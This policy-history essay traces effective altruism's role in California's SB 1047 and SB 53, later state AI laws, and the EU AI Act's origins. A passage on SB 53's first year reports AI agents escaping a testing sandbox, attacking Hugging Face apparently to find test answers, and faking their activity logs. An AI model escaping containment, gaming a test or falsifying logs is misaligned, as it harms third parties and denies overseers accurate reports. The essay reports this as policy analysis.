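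Several parts of the bill have other known sources, so "in all but name" still goes too far. The threshold of 10^26 operations came from Biden's order. Economic Security California Action argued for the pricing rules, saying that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to computing power. Astral Codex Ten credits the same group with CalCompute, though Wiener's office had traced that idea to a Stanford proposal in 2023. The Senate committee's staff wrote a new definition of artificial intelligence and suggested outside audits, which the Future of Life Institute had also requested. According to Ball, the Center for AI Safety had proposed strict rules for models above 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the bill's threshold. If Hendrycks had been free to write what he liked, the bill would probably have covered many more models.

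Ball thought the movement's influence on Wiener went back further. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to campaigns for more housing, one of Wiener's main causes. California YIMBY had received $500,000 of that by the time it sponsored SB 10, his successful housing bill. These grants may explain how Wiener came to know people in the movement, but they are weak evidence about his views on AI.

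### The objections and the replies

Many critics thought the bill would end the release of powerful open-weight models. Anyone can download and modify these models, and the developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Fortune (2024) quoted Yann LeCun endorsing an argument by Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI". The AI Alliance, a group of developers and users that favours open innovation, called the requirements technically infeasible in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*.

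The complaint about shutdowns was reasonable at first, because the Senate committee had described a "kill switch" that covered all copies and derivative models "on all computers and storage devices". The final text limited the duty to copies that the developer controlled, but the developer still had to take reasonable care over what other people might do with a released model. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* accepted this consequence and said that developers should avoid releasing weights when the risks were real and unreasonable. The remaining dispute was whether such risks would arise, which nobody could settle in 2024.

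The final text may also have contained a drafting mistake that favoured open-weight developers. Read literally, its definition of a modified copy included fine-tuned versions only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which is probably far more than a terrorist would spend. Developers would still have had to test whether people could make their original model dangerous by modifying it.

Ball also objected that the bill would make developers liable for crimes that other people committed with their models. Anthropic, which wanted a narrower bill, gave the best defence of this kind of liability. An AI developer can train its model to refuse to help with a terrorist attack, whereas a laptop's manufacturer cannot stop someone from planning one on the laptop, so a court would not blame the manufacturer. The argument is weaker for open-weight models, since users can train the refusals away,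 but the developer knows this before it publishes the weights. The final bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the duties were too vague. The early text required developers to follow "all covered guidance", which included industry practices that nobody had yet agreed on. The coalition also objected that developers had to judge a model's safety before training it but could not test it until they had trained it. The Senate committee's staff rejected the second objection because they expected most developers to say they could not rule out danger and then train the model under the required protections. But the staff agreed that the language on guidance was "arguably overly vague". By August, the bill only required developers to consider official guidance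 and industry practice, and to take reasonable care, a standard from ordinary negligence law. Courts would still have had to decide what reasonable care meant for a technology with few settled practices.

Investors warned that the bill would harm startups. Wiener replied that it applied only to the few companies that could spend more than $100 million on training a model, but the March text had contained no such minimum. That text also had a clause covering models with performance similar to the largest ones, so a startup that matched them at low cost could have been covered. Adding the minimum removed that risk, but startups might still have been harmed indirectly by losing the free models on which they built their products.

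Some venture capital firms spread a rumour that the bill would send startup founders to jail. The Brookings Institution called this a misrepresentation (Zeff 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). The early text did mention perjury, but this concerned false certificates for the largest models.

Opponents also said that regulation should be left to the federal government. The trade coalition warned of conflicting state rules and pointed out that NIST was already writing guidelines. Wiener agreed that Congress should act, but said it had "a very poor record" of regulating technology companies. Anthropic also feared that Congress would not act in time.

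The last objection concerned a possible conflict of interest. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells AI security tools and launched publicly in July 2024. Pirate Wires pointed out that developers might buy its products to satisfy the bill's audit rules. Gray Swan replied that it was not and would never be a compliance auditor, and that its business did not depend on the bill. Hendrycks still gave up his stake and stayed on as an unpaid adviser, according to Fortune (2024). Astral Codex Ten puts the value of his AI company shares at about $20 million.

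Gray Swan's answer was incomplete, because a company facing an audit has a reason to buy testing tools even from a firm that does no auditing. Hendrycks therefore had a real conflict of interest, and he should have dealt with it before a magazine wrote about it. But giving up the shares is good evidence that he did not support the bill to make money. Some of his critics also had interests at stake. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose article against the bill influenced members of Congress, had founded a startup with money from Andreessen Horowitz, the firm that campaigned most loudly against the bill.

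### What Anthropic asked for and got

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes but let them decide the details of their precautions. It said its leaders had spent months on a safety policy and found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. It argued that state officials who had never built a frontier model would probably do worse.

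Wiener proposed amendments in response to Anthropic and others, and the committee passed them on 15 August, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The bill as passed met some of Anthropic's requests.

| Anthropic's request | The bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Sharply limit enforcement before any harm | Partly met: large penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could seek a court order earlier |
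| Let courts consider the quality of a company's protocol | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Met, but another agency and a new board took over some of its work |
| Remove the rules on uniform prices | Met |
| Remove mentions of perjury | Met |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | Not met |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Not met: the limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Exclude contractors from the whistleblower rules | Not met |
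| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Not met, though the harm had to be of comparable severity |

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's new text was about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It believed that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was "not certain of this". Astral Codex Ten counts this as support, which overstates the company's commitment.

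The episode suggests that effective altruism is not a single lobby. A company with many ties to the movement, and commercial interests of its own, succeeded in weakening the duties in a bill whose best-known sponsor depended partly on the movement's money.

Anthropic blamed part of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who it thought had been too slow to see the damage that unnecessary provisions could do. One of its examples was the pricing rules, which had come from the sponsor outside the AI safety community.

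The amendments did not satisfy the Democrats in Congress who had written to Newsom opposing the bill. On 19 August the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but told the Assembly's speaker that "substantial problems" remained.

### The votes and the two sides

The Senate first passed the bill 32–1 in May, according to a copy of its Wikipedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly passed it on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text the next day. Wiener's office reported votes of 49–15 in the Assembly (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and 29–9 in the Senate (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). The Wikipedia copy lists 48–16 and 30–9, and FastDemocracy's roll call also lists 48 Assembly votes in favour. Wiener's office probably published its figures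 before one member in each house changed or added a vote.

In March the committee had listed 41 organisations in support, including the sponsors. Many, such as Redwood Research and student groups at Harvard and MIT, worked on AI safety. Many others were small technology companies, but only one was a labour organisation, which represented ironworkers. Nine business groups opposed the bill.

Both sides grew over the summer. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the bill, as did Elon Musk, whose company xAI had Hendrycks as a safety adviser. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener named two supporters with defence backgrounds: Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence. In a poll with neutral wording agreed on by people from both sides, Californians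 favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25, according to Astral Codex Ten.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, along with Andreessen Horowitz and several prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna. Ball adds that hundreds of academics had called the bill unworkable. Wiener noted that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". The fact that three of the largest developers opposed the bill also counts against another common charge, that it was a scheme by large AI companies to keep out competitors.

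### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected the bill on 29 September, mainly because it chose which models to regulate by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of large models, whether or not anyone used them for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

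Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". His stated reasons for the veto therefore did not include the objection about federal jurisdiction, which was very important to the trade groups.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and wished the governor's office had raised these points while the bill could still be changed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill who writes the newsletter thezvi, argued that it mostly required developers to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it.

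Newsom's objection that the bill covered too few models resembled an argument the Chamber of Commerce coalition had made in March, when it warned that small models could be much more dangerous than large ones. The trade groups may not have wanted rules for small models either, and Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone really thought the bill covered too few models. The March text had dealt with part of the objection, because its clause on similar performance would have covered efficient models whatever their size. The committee's staff had criticised that clause as unclear. Legislators removed it, which made the bill more predictable for developers but also made it easier for Newsom to say that it missed dangerous models.

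His complaint about basic functions was weaker. The bill dealt with harms such as biological weapons, and a model that can help make one is dangerous even if most of its users only want help with emails. A rule for high-risk uses would not stop a terrorist, because it would put the duties on the user, who could ignore them.

Supporters suspected that Newsom had other motives. Ron Conway, a technology investor, had helped him survive a recall election in 2021, giving $200,000 to that campaign. Astral Codex Ten reports that Conway apparently lobbied against the bill, and names Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan as other influential opponents. Its account relies on anonymous sources from the losing side. Lobbying by an important donor could have affected Newsom's decision, but there is no public evidence that it was decisive.

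### How far the EA label hurt the bill

Newsom did not mention effective altruism or the sponsors in his veto message. The trade groups and the AI Alliance attacked duties and costs that would have been the same under any sponsor. Pelosi relied on Li's article about open-source software. Even Ball, who emphasized the connection to effective altruism most, began with liability and open-weight models.

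The timing also suggests that the label did limited damage. Pirate Wires published its story about Hendrycks in July, and at the end of August the bill still won about three quarters of the votes cast in each house. Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, but OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and members of Congress also campaigned against it during those three months, and any of their campaigns could explain the change.

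The label probably did more harm among technology workers and investors, who read publications such as Pirate Wires. It gave them a reason to distrust the sponsors' motives and to see the bill as the project of a small group with strange beliefs. The March list of supporters made this easier, because so many of them worked on AI safety that an opponent could call the coalition narrow with little exaggeration. The actors and generals joined only later. A broader coalition in February might have protected the bill better than any reply about effective altruism, although Conway and OpenAI would still have opposed it.

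### How much of the bill was the movement's

Wiener chose the subject and controlled the text, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund probably wrote more of the first version than any other outside group, though no one can tell how much without seeing the drafts. The movement's funding therefore contributed more directly to this bill than to anything in London, and probably more than RAND's help did to Biden's order.

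The legislature kept the safety protocol, the shutdown duty and the whistleblower rules but removed the separate regulator and the threat of perjury. Newsom vetoed the bill and announced the same day that experts would help the state develop better safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Li helped lead that group, and its work contributed to SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed a year later.

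California would have regulated AI in 2024 without effective altruism. Legislators were considering dozens of AI bills that spring, and in the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed more than a dozen that addressed what he called specific, known risks. A bill about catastrophes would have been much less likely without the movement's help. Wiener could have taken the threshold from Biden's order and the protocol from the companies' own policies, and Hinton and Bengio would presumably have supported the result. But his first named adviser on the subject and his most important sponsor both came from the research community that EA donors had built up. Without that community, he would probably have introduced such a bill later, or with far less technical detail.

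## SB 53 and the state laws that followed it

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and follow them. It leaves out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the standard of care that companies had fought in 2024. A group that received money from donors close to effective altruism helped draft SB 53, but the law's central idea came from experts the governor had chosen. One of the experts' leaders had campaigned against SB 1047.

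### From the veto to a new bill

On the day of the veto, Newsom named three people to lead a working group on frontier models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court judge who was then running the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which proposed principles for legislation and described its approach as "trust but verify".

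In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning. AI changes so quickly that regulating early may lock in a bad policy, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that produces evidence can ease this problem. Developers know most about their own models, so they should design the precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies should be able to check their claims.

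This suited Newsom, who had asked for rules based on evidence. Senator Scott Wiener had started the year with a smaller bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute, the public computing cluster he had wanted since 2023. On 9 July he announced amendments that turned it into a disclosure bill for the largest AI companies. He credited the working group's recommendations in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on advice he had commissioned.

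### The sponsors and the companies

The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project as sponsors. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which critics had accused of writing that bill, was not a sponsor this time.

Encode is tied to the movement through support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Economic Security California Action has no such tie on record and had its own reasons to want the bill. Its *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) listed access to computing power before safety among the things the law would achieve. The legislature's analysis does not show who funds the Secure AI Project.

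Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, near the end of the session. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the company would have preferred a federal law but argued that the technology would advance before Washington agreed on one. It also liked that the bill relied on disclosure instead of detailed technical requirements, which was much the same approach it had asked for in 2024.

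OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose SB 53, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law*, a news report that the blog meetrajeshwar reposted in 2025. After the signing, Meta's spokesman called the law "a positive step". But OpenAI had tried to narrow it. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) describes a letter in which OpenAI asked Newsom's office to treat companies as already compliant if they signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel and formerly of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, argued that this could exempt OpenAI and other large developers from the law's main duties.

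The final law contains a much narrower provision, which lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own only if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. A company's agreement with a federal agency does not qualify.

Trade groups objected more openly. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called the bill "overly prescriptive" and its reporting duties vague, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). Andreessen Horowitz had led the campaign against SB 1047, but its reaction to this law was mild. The firm found some provisions thoughtful but feared that the law would strengthen the largest companies, Jacobs reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*.

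The opposition was milder partly because legislators had weakened the bill in September. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm. The amendments also let companies keep their risk assessments of internally used models from the public. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, links the weakening to industry lobbying.

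The Senate approved the amended bill by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The legislature's support had hardly changed since SB 1047, which passed by almost the same margin. SB 53 became law because the governor and some of the companies would accept it.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while legislators were still negotiating, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode. The company was fighting a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused it of betraying its founding purpose as a non-profit, and it suspected that Musk was paying some of its critics. According to The Verge's article *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, the company also asked Encode for all its documents on SB 53 or the bill's "potential impact on OpenAI".

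Calvin kept quiet until Newsom had signed the bill, because he did not want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from it. On 10 October he accused the company of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog the Midas Project, published a similar account, saying OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. At least seven non-profits received subpoenas, and six of them had no part in the lawsuit, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

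Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk in court and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with its commercial rivals. He added that subpoenas are a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit, and The Decoder reports that he denied Calvin's allegations. Encode had filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments, but it denied taking money from him or having any contact with him.

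Kwon's explanation is a reasonable defence of the questions about Musk, since Encode had chosen to enter the case. It is much less convincing for the demand about SB 53, because a state bill on safety plans had little to do with whether OpenAI had betrayed its founders. It also doesn't explain why the company targeted groups that had filed nothing in court. Musk does have an indirect financial link to Encode through his donation to the Future of Life Institute, one of Encode's supporters, but he made that donation five years before Encode began.

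Some criticism came from inside OpenAI, where Joshua Achiam, the head of mission alignment, wrote that the affair "doesn't seem great". Encode refused to hand over any documents and told Goldman that OpenAI had not replied. There is no public sign that the subpoenas changed the bill, but they put a heavy burden on Encode, which had three full-time employees. It avoided large legal bills only because lawyers represented it for free.

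### What SB 53 requires

The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes based on the results, how it protects model weights, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally. The company must review the plan every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

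The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision;
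- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Companies choose their own tests and precautions. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they managed these risks. But the law requires companies to follow their published plans, which had previously been voluntary promises.

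Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from its own internal use of its models.

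Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state keeps the reports confidential and publishes only anonymous totals.

The whistleblower rules protect employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed the rules.

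SB 53 gives safety staff real rights, so "illusion" is too strong a word for their protections, though it is closer to the truth for everyone else. California's general whistleblower law still protects an engineer outside the safety staff who reports that her employer has broken SB 53. She has much less protection if she reports a danger that breaks no law, and many dangers from a technology this new may be legal.

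Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident would break the law but not face a fine under it.

### One developer under both bills

Both bills would have covered a developer with annual revenue of $600 million that had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, using $150 million of computing.

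| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Why it applies | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | More than 10^26 operations; full duties because revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Standard of care | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None |
| Shutdown | Be able to stop training and every copy it controls | None |
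| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but the plan must cover the use of outside assessors |
| Incident report | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees who handle the risk of critical incidents |
| Largest penalty | $15 million, then $45 million for a later violation, if there was harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

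SB 1047's fines of $15 million and $45 million are 10 and 30 percent of the model's computing cost. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, a sixth of one percent of the company's yearly revenue, so the attorney general would need to prove 15 separate violations of the most serious kind to reach $15 million. But SB 53 allows penalties for paperwork violations that harm nobody, while SB 1047 reserved its largest fines for actual or imminent harm.

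If computing became cheaper and the training run in the example cost $90 million, SB 1047 would no longer apply, but SB 53 would. If instead the company's revenue were $450 million, SB 1047 would apply in full, while SB 53 would require only the basic transparency report, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

The law firm Steptoe identifies the "kill switch" and third-party audits as the main requirements missing from the final law. The lack of a standard of care may matter as much. SB 53 mentions "due care" only in its opening findings, which impose no duty. People hurt by a model can still sue under ordinary negligence law, but without SB 1047's account of what a careful developer does.

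### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and within six weeks a watchdog group made the first public accusation of a violation, claiming that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models able to work autonomously for long periods, and that this model had not shown that ability. But the company also said it had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. Calvin accused OpenAI of refusing to admit that it had not followed its plan.

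The dispute was about a possible violation of state law, whereas before 2026 it would have been about a broken promise. It also exposed a weakness in letting companies write their own rules, since a company can use ambiguity in its framework to defend itself.

The law's largest test came in July, when AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. About 700 agents joined the attack, apparently looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI did not have to report the attack to California. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that "it did not meet the threshold".

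Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack caused none of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

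The exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests, because it applies to an evaluation designed to produce the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A stricter regulator could therefore have argued that the fourth category applied, though it would also have had to show the greater catastrophic risk.

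Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its auditors would have checked whether OpenAI followed its safety protocol, but the protocol might not have covered this kind of escape.

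The investigation did show a weakness of voluntary scrutiny. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research to study 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A statutory auditor could more easily have refused such limits.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public cannot easily check. The Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a channel for confidential reports, but the office's first annual summary of incidents is not due until 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

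California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The complaint claims that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the suit singled out the company for a problem "identified by every major AI lab", and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

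The title page of California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part, because an unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another statute. But Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. The older laws allow such an order, while SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for fines.

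### Did the law change what companies do?

Much of SB 53 turned existing practice into law. The legislature found that the major developers had already made published frameworks an "industry best practice", although their reporting was inconsistent. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, most of the large developers had promised governments that they would publish such frameworks.

The rules on internal use were newer. The summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, which no major developer then did (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). The September amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries, so companies must now tell the state about any such assessments, but outsiders cannot judge their quality.

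The law also requires a company that abandons a promise to publish the change and its reasons, which makes this harder to do quietly but still legal. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at certain danger points. Rivals could respond to such changes by weakening their own plans, and each would still comply with the law.

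Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the same feature, arguing that disclosure leaves room for experiment and lets later rules respond to demonstrated risks. That defence depends on the state learning about the risks. In the Hugging Face case, the details came from the victim, OpenAI and investigators OpenAI had invited.

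OpenAI's position has changed considerably. In June 2026 it proposed that Congress write SB 53 and similar state laws into federal law and then displace the state versions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that in August, after the attack, the company asked the state to add monitoring during training and stronger cybersecurity rules. OpenAI had sought a broad exemption a year earlier, but it presumably found that complying with the law cost little. The attack had also given it a strong reason to look cooperative.

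### New York, Illinois and California's audit laws

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Assemblyman Alex Bores, whose later campaign for Congress drew money from both sides of the AI industry, wrote the bill. According to a comparison by the trade group CCIA, New York's bill required companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while California's gave them 15 days. New York's bill was less demanding in its threshold for serious harm, which was 100 deaths or serious injuries, compared with 50 in California's.

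NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, though it kept the 72-hour deadline. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies can use much the same documents to comply in both states. The concessions Wiener had made to Newsom and the industry in California also shaped New York's law.

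Illinois went further with SB 315, which was still pending when OpenAI published its proposal in June 2026. It became the first American law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Such audits were one of the main duties California lost when SB 1047 failed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

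KTVU credits the Illinois law to Representative Daniel Didech and the New York law to Bores, and names no outside sponsor for either. Those states have no equivalent of California's formal sponsors, so public records show less of advocacy groups' involvement. Calvin's title at Encode, vice-president of state affairs, suggests that the group was working on such laws generally, but it isn't evidence that Encode wrote any of them.

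In February 2026, Wiener predicted that audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). They began to return sooner, in September, when Newsom signed two bills, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, sets up a public register of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

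As CBS News describes them, these laws regulate audits and auditors, whereas SB 1047 would have required every covered developer to hire an auditor. They also apply to AI systems in general, so they serve people worried about unfair decisions as well as catastrophes. CBS News names only the two legislators and mentions no group with ties to effective altruism.

The movement's institutions are more visible in the implementation of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* has two co-authors who work at GovAI, which Open Philanthropy has funded, two who have since joined Coefficient Giving, and one who has moved to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic. But Dean Ball, who attacked SB 1047 as the movement's project, sat on the report's advisory group and now works for OpenAI. As in London in 2023, funders, companies and governments have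 hired from the same small group of experts.

### Who wrote SB 53, and who else would have

Wiener wrote the bill, the governor's working group supplied its structure, and Newsom's office and the companies influenced its final terms. The Decoder reports that Encode helped draft it, so donors close to the movement paid for part of the work. But no account of SB 53 describes an EA-linked group playing as large a part in the drafting as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund did in SB 1047.

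The sponsors kept the parts of the earlier bill that companies could accept, mainly the requirement to publish a plan and follow it, along with weaker versions of the incident reporting and whistleblower rules. They lost nearly everything that would have let an outsider judge or stop a developer, including the audit requirement, which Illinois adopted two years after Newsom vetoed the earlier bill.

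By the summer of 2025, SB 53 depended little on the effective altruism movement. Newsom had publicly promised safeguards, his experts had recommended disclosure, and the main developers already published safety plans. Wiener could have written a similar law with Economic Security California Action as his only sponsor, although it might have had weaker rules on loss of control.

Newsom set up the working group because he had just vetoed SB 1047, a bill that owed much to researchers and advocates with EA funding. That failed bill was therefore the movement's largest contribution to SB 53. Without it, California might well have had no frontier AI law when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and legislators would then have written one during a scandal, perhaps with the audits and shutdown duties that Wiener had given up.

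## How general-purpose AI models came into the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. The proposal covered particular uses of AI and had no rules for the models behind them. The version adopted in 2024 imposes duties on every company that supplies a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model in Europe, and extra duties on the developers of the most powerful ones. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which received early funding from effective altruism's largest donors, asked for rules on such models more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. By the end of 2023, small businesses, digital rights groups and some prominent critics of effective altruism also wanted such rules.

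### A law about uses

Three institutions make EU laws. The Commission writes a proposal. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the elected Parliament each draft amendments. Negotiators from all three then agree on a final text in closed meetings called trilogues.

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants, and left most others almost unregulated. This approach did not suit models with no particular purpose. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, explains that EU product safety law starts from what a product is for. The developer of a language model cannot foresee everything people will do with it. Under the proposal, a small company that built a tool for sorting job applications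 on top of someone else's language model would have had to make the tool comply with the high-risk requirements, even though another company had chosen the model's training data.

Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2021, added an article on "general purpose AI systems" to the draft Act. Jones (2022) wrote in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* that this draft would have exempted them from regulation altogether. France took over the presidency in January 2022. According to Jones in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, France's draft that May instead required the builders of these systems to demonstrate appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain a risk management system.

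The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the Commission to work out the difficult details later. France's draft was already seven months old, so ChatGPT was not the reason governments had taken up the subject.

### FLI's early campaign

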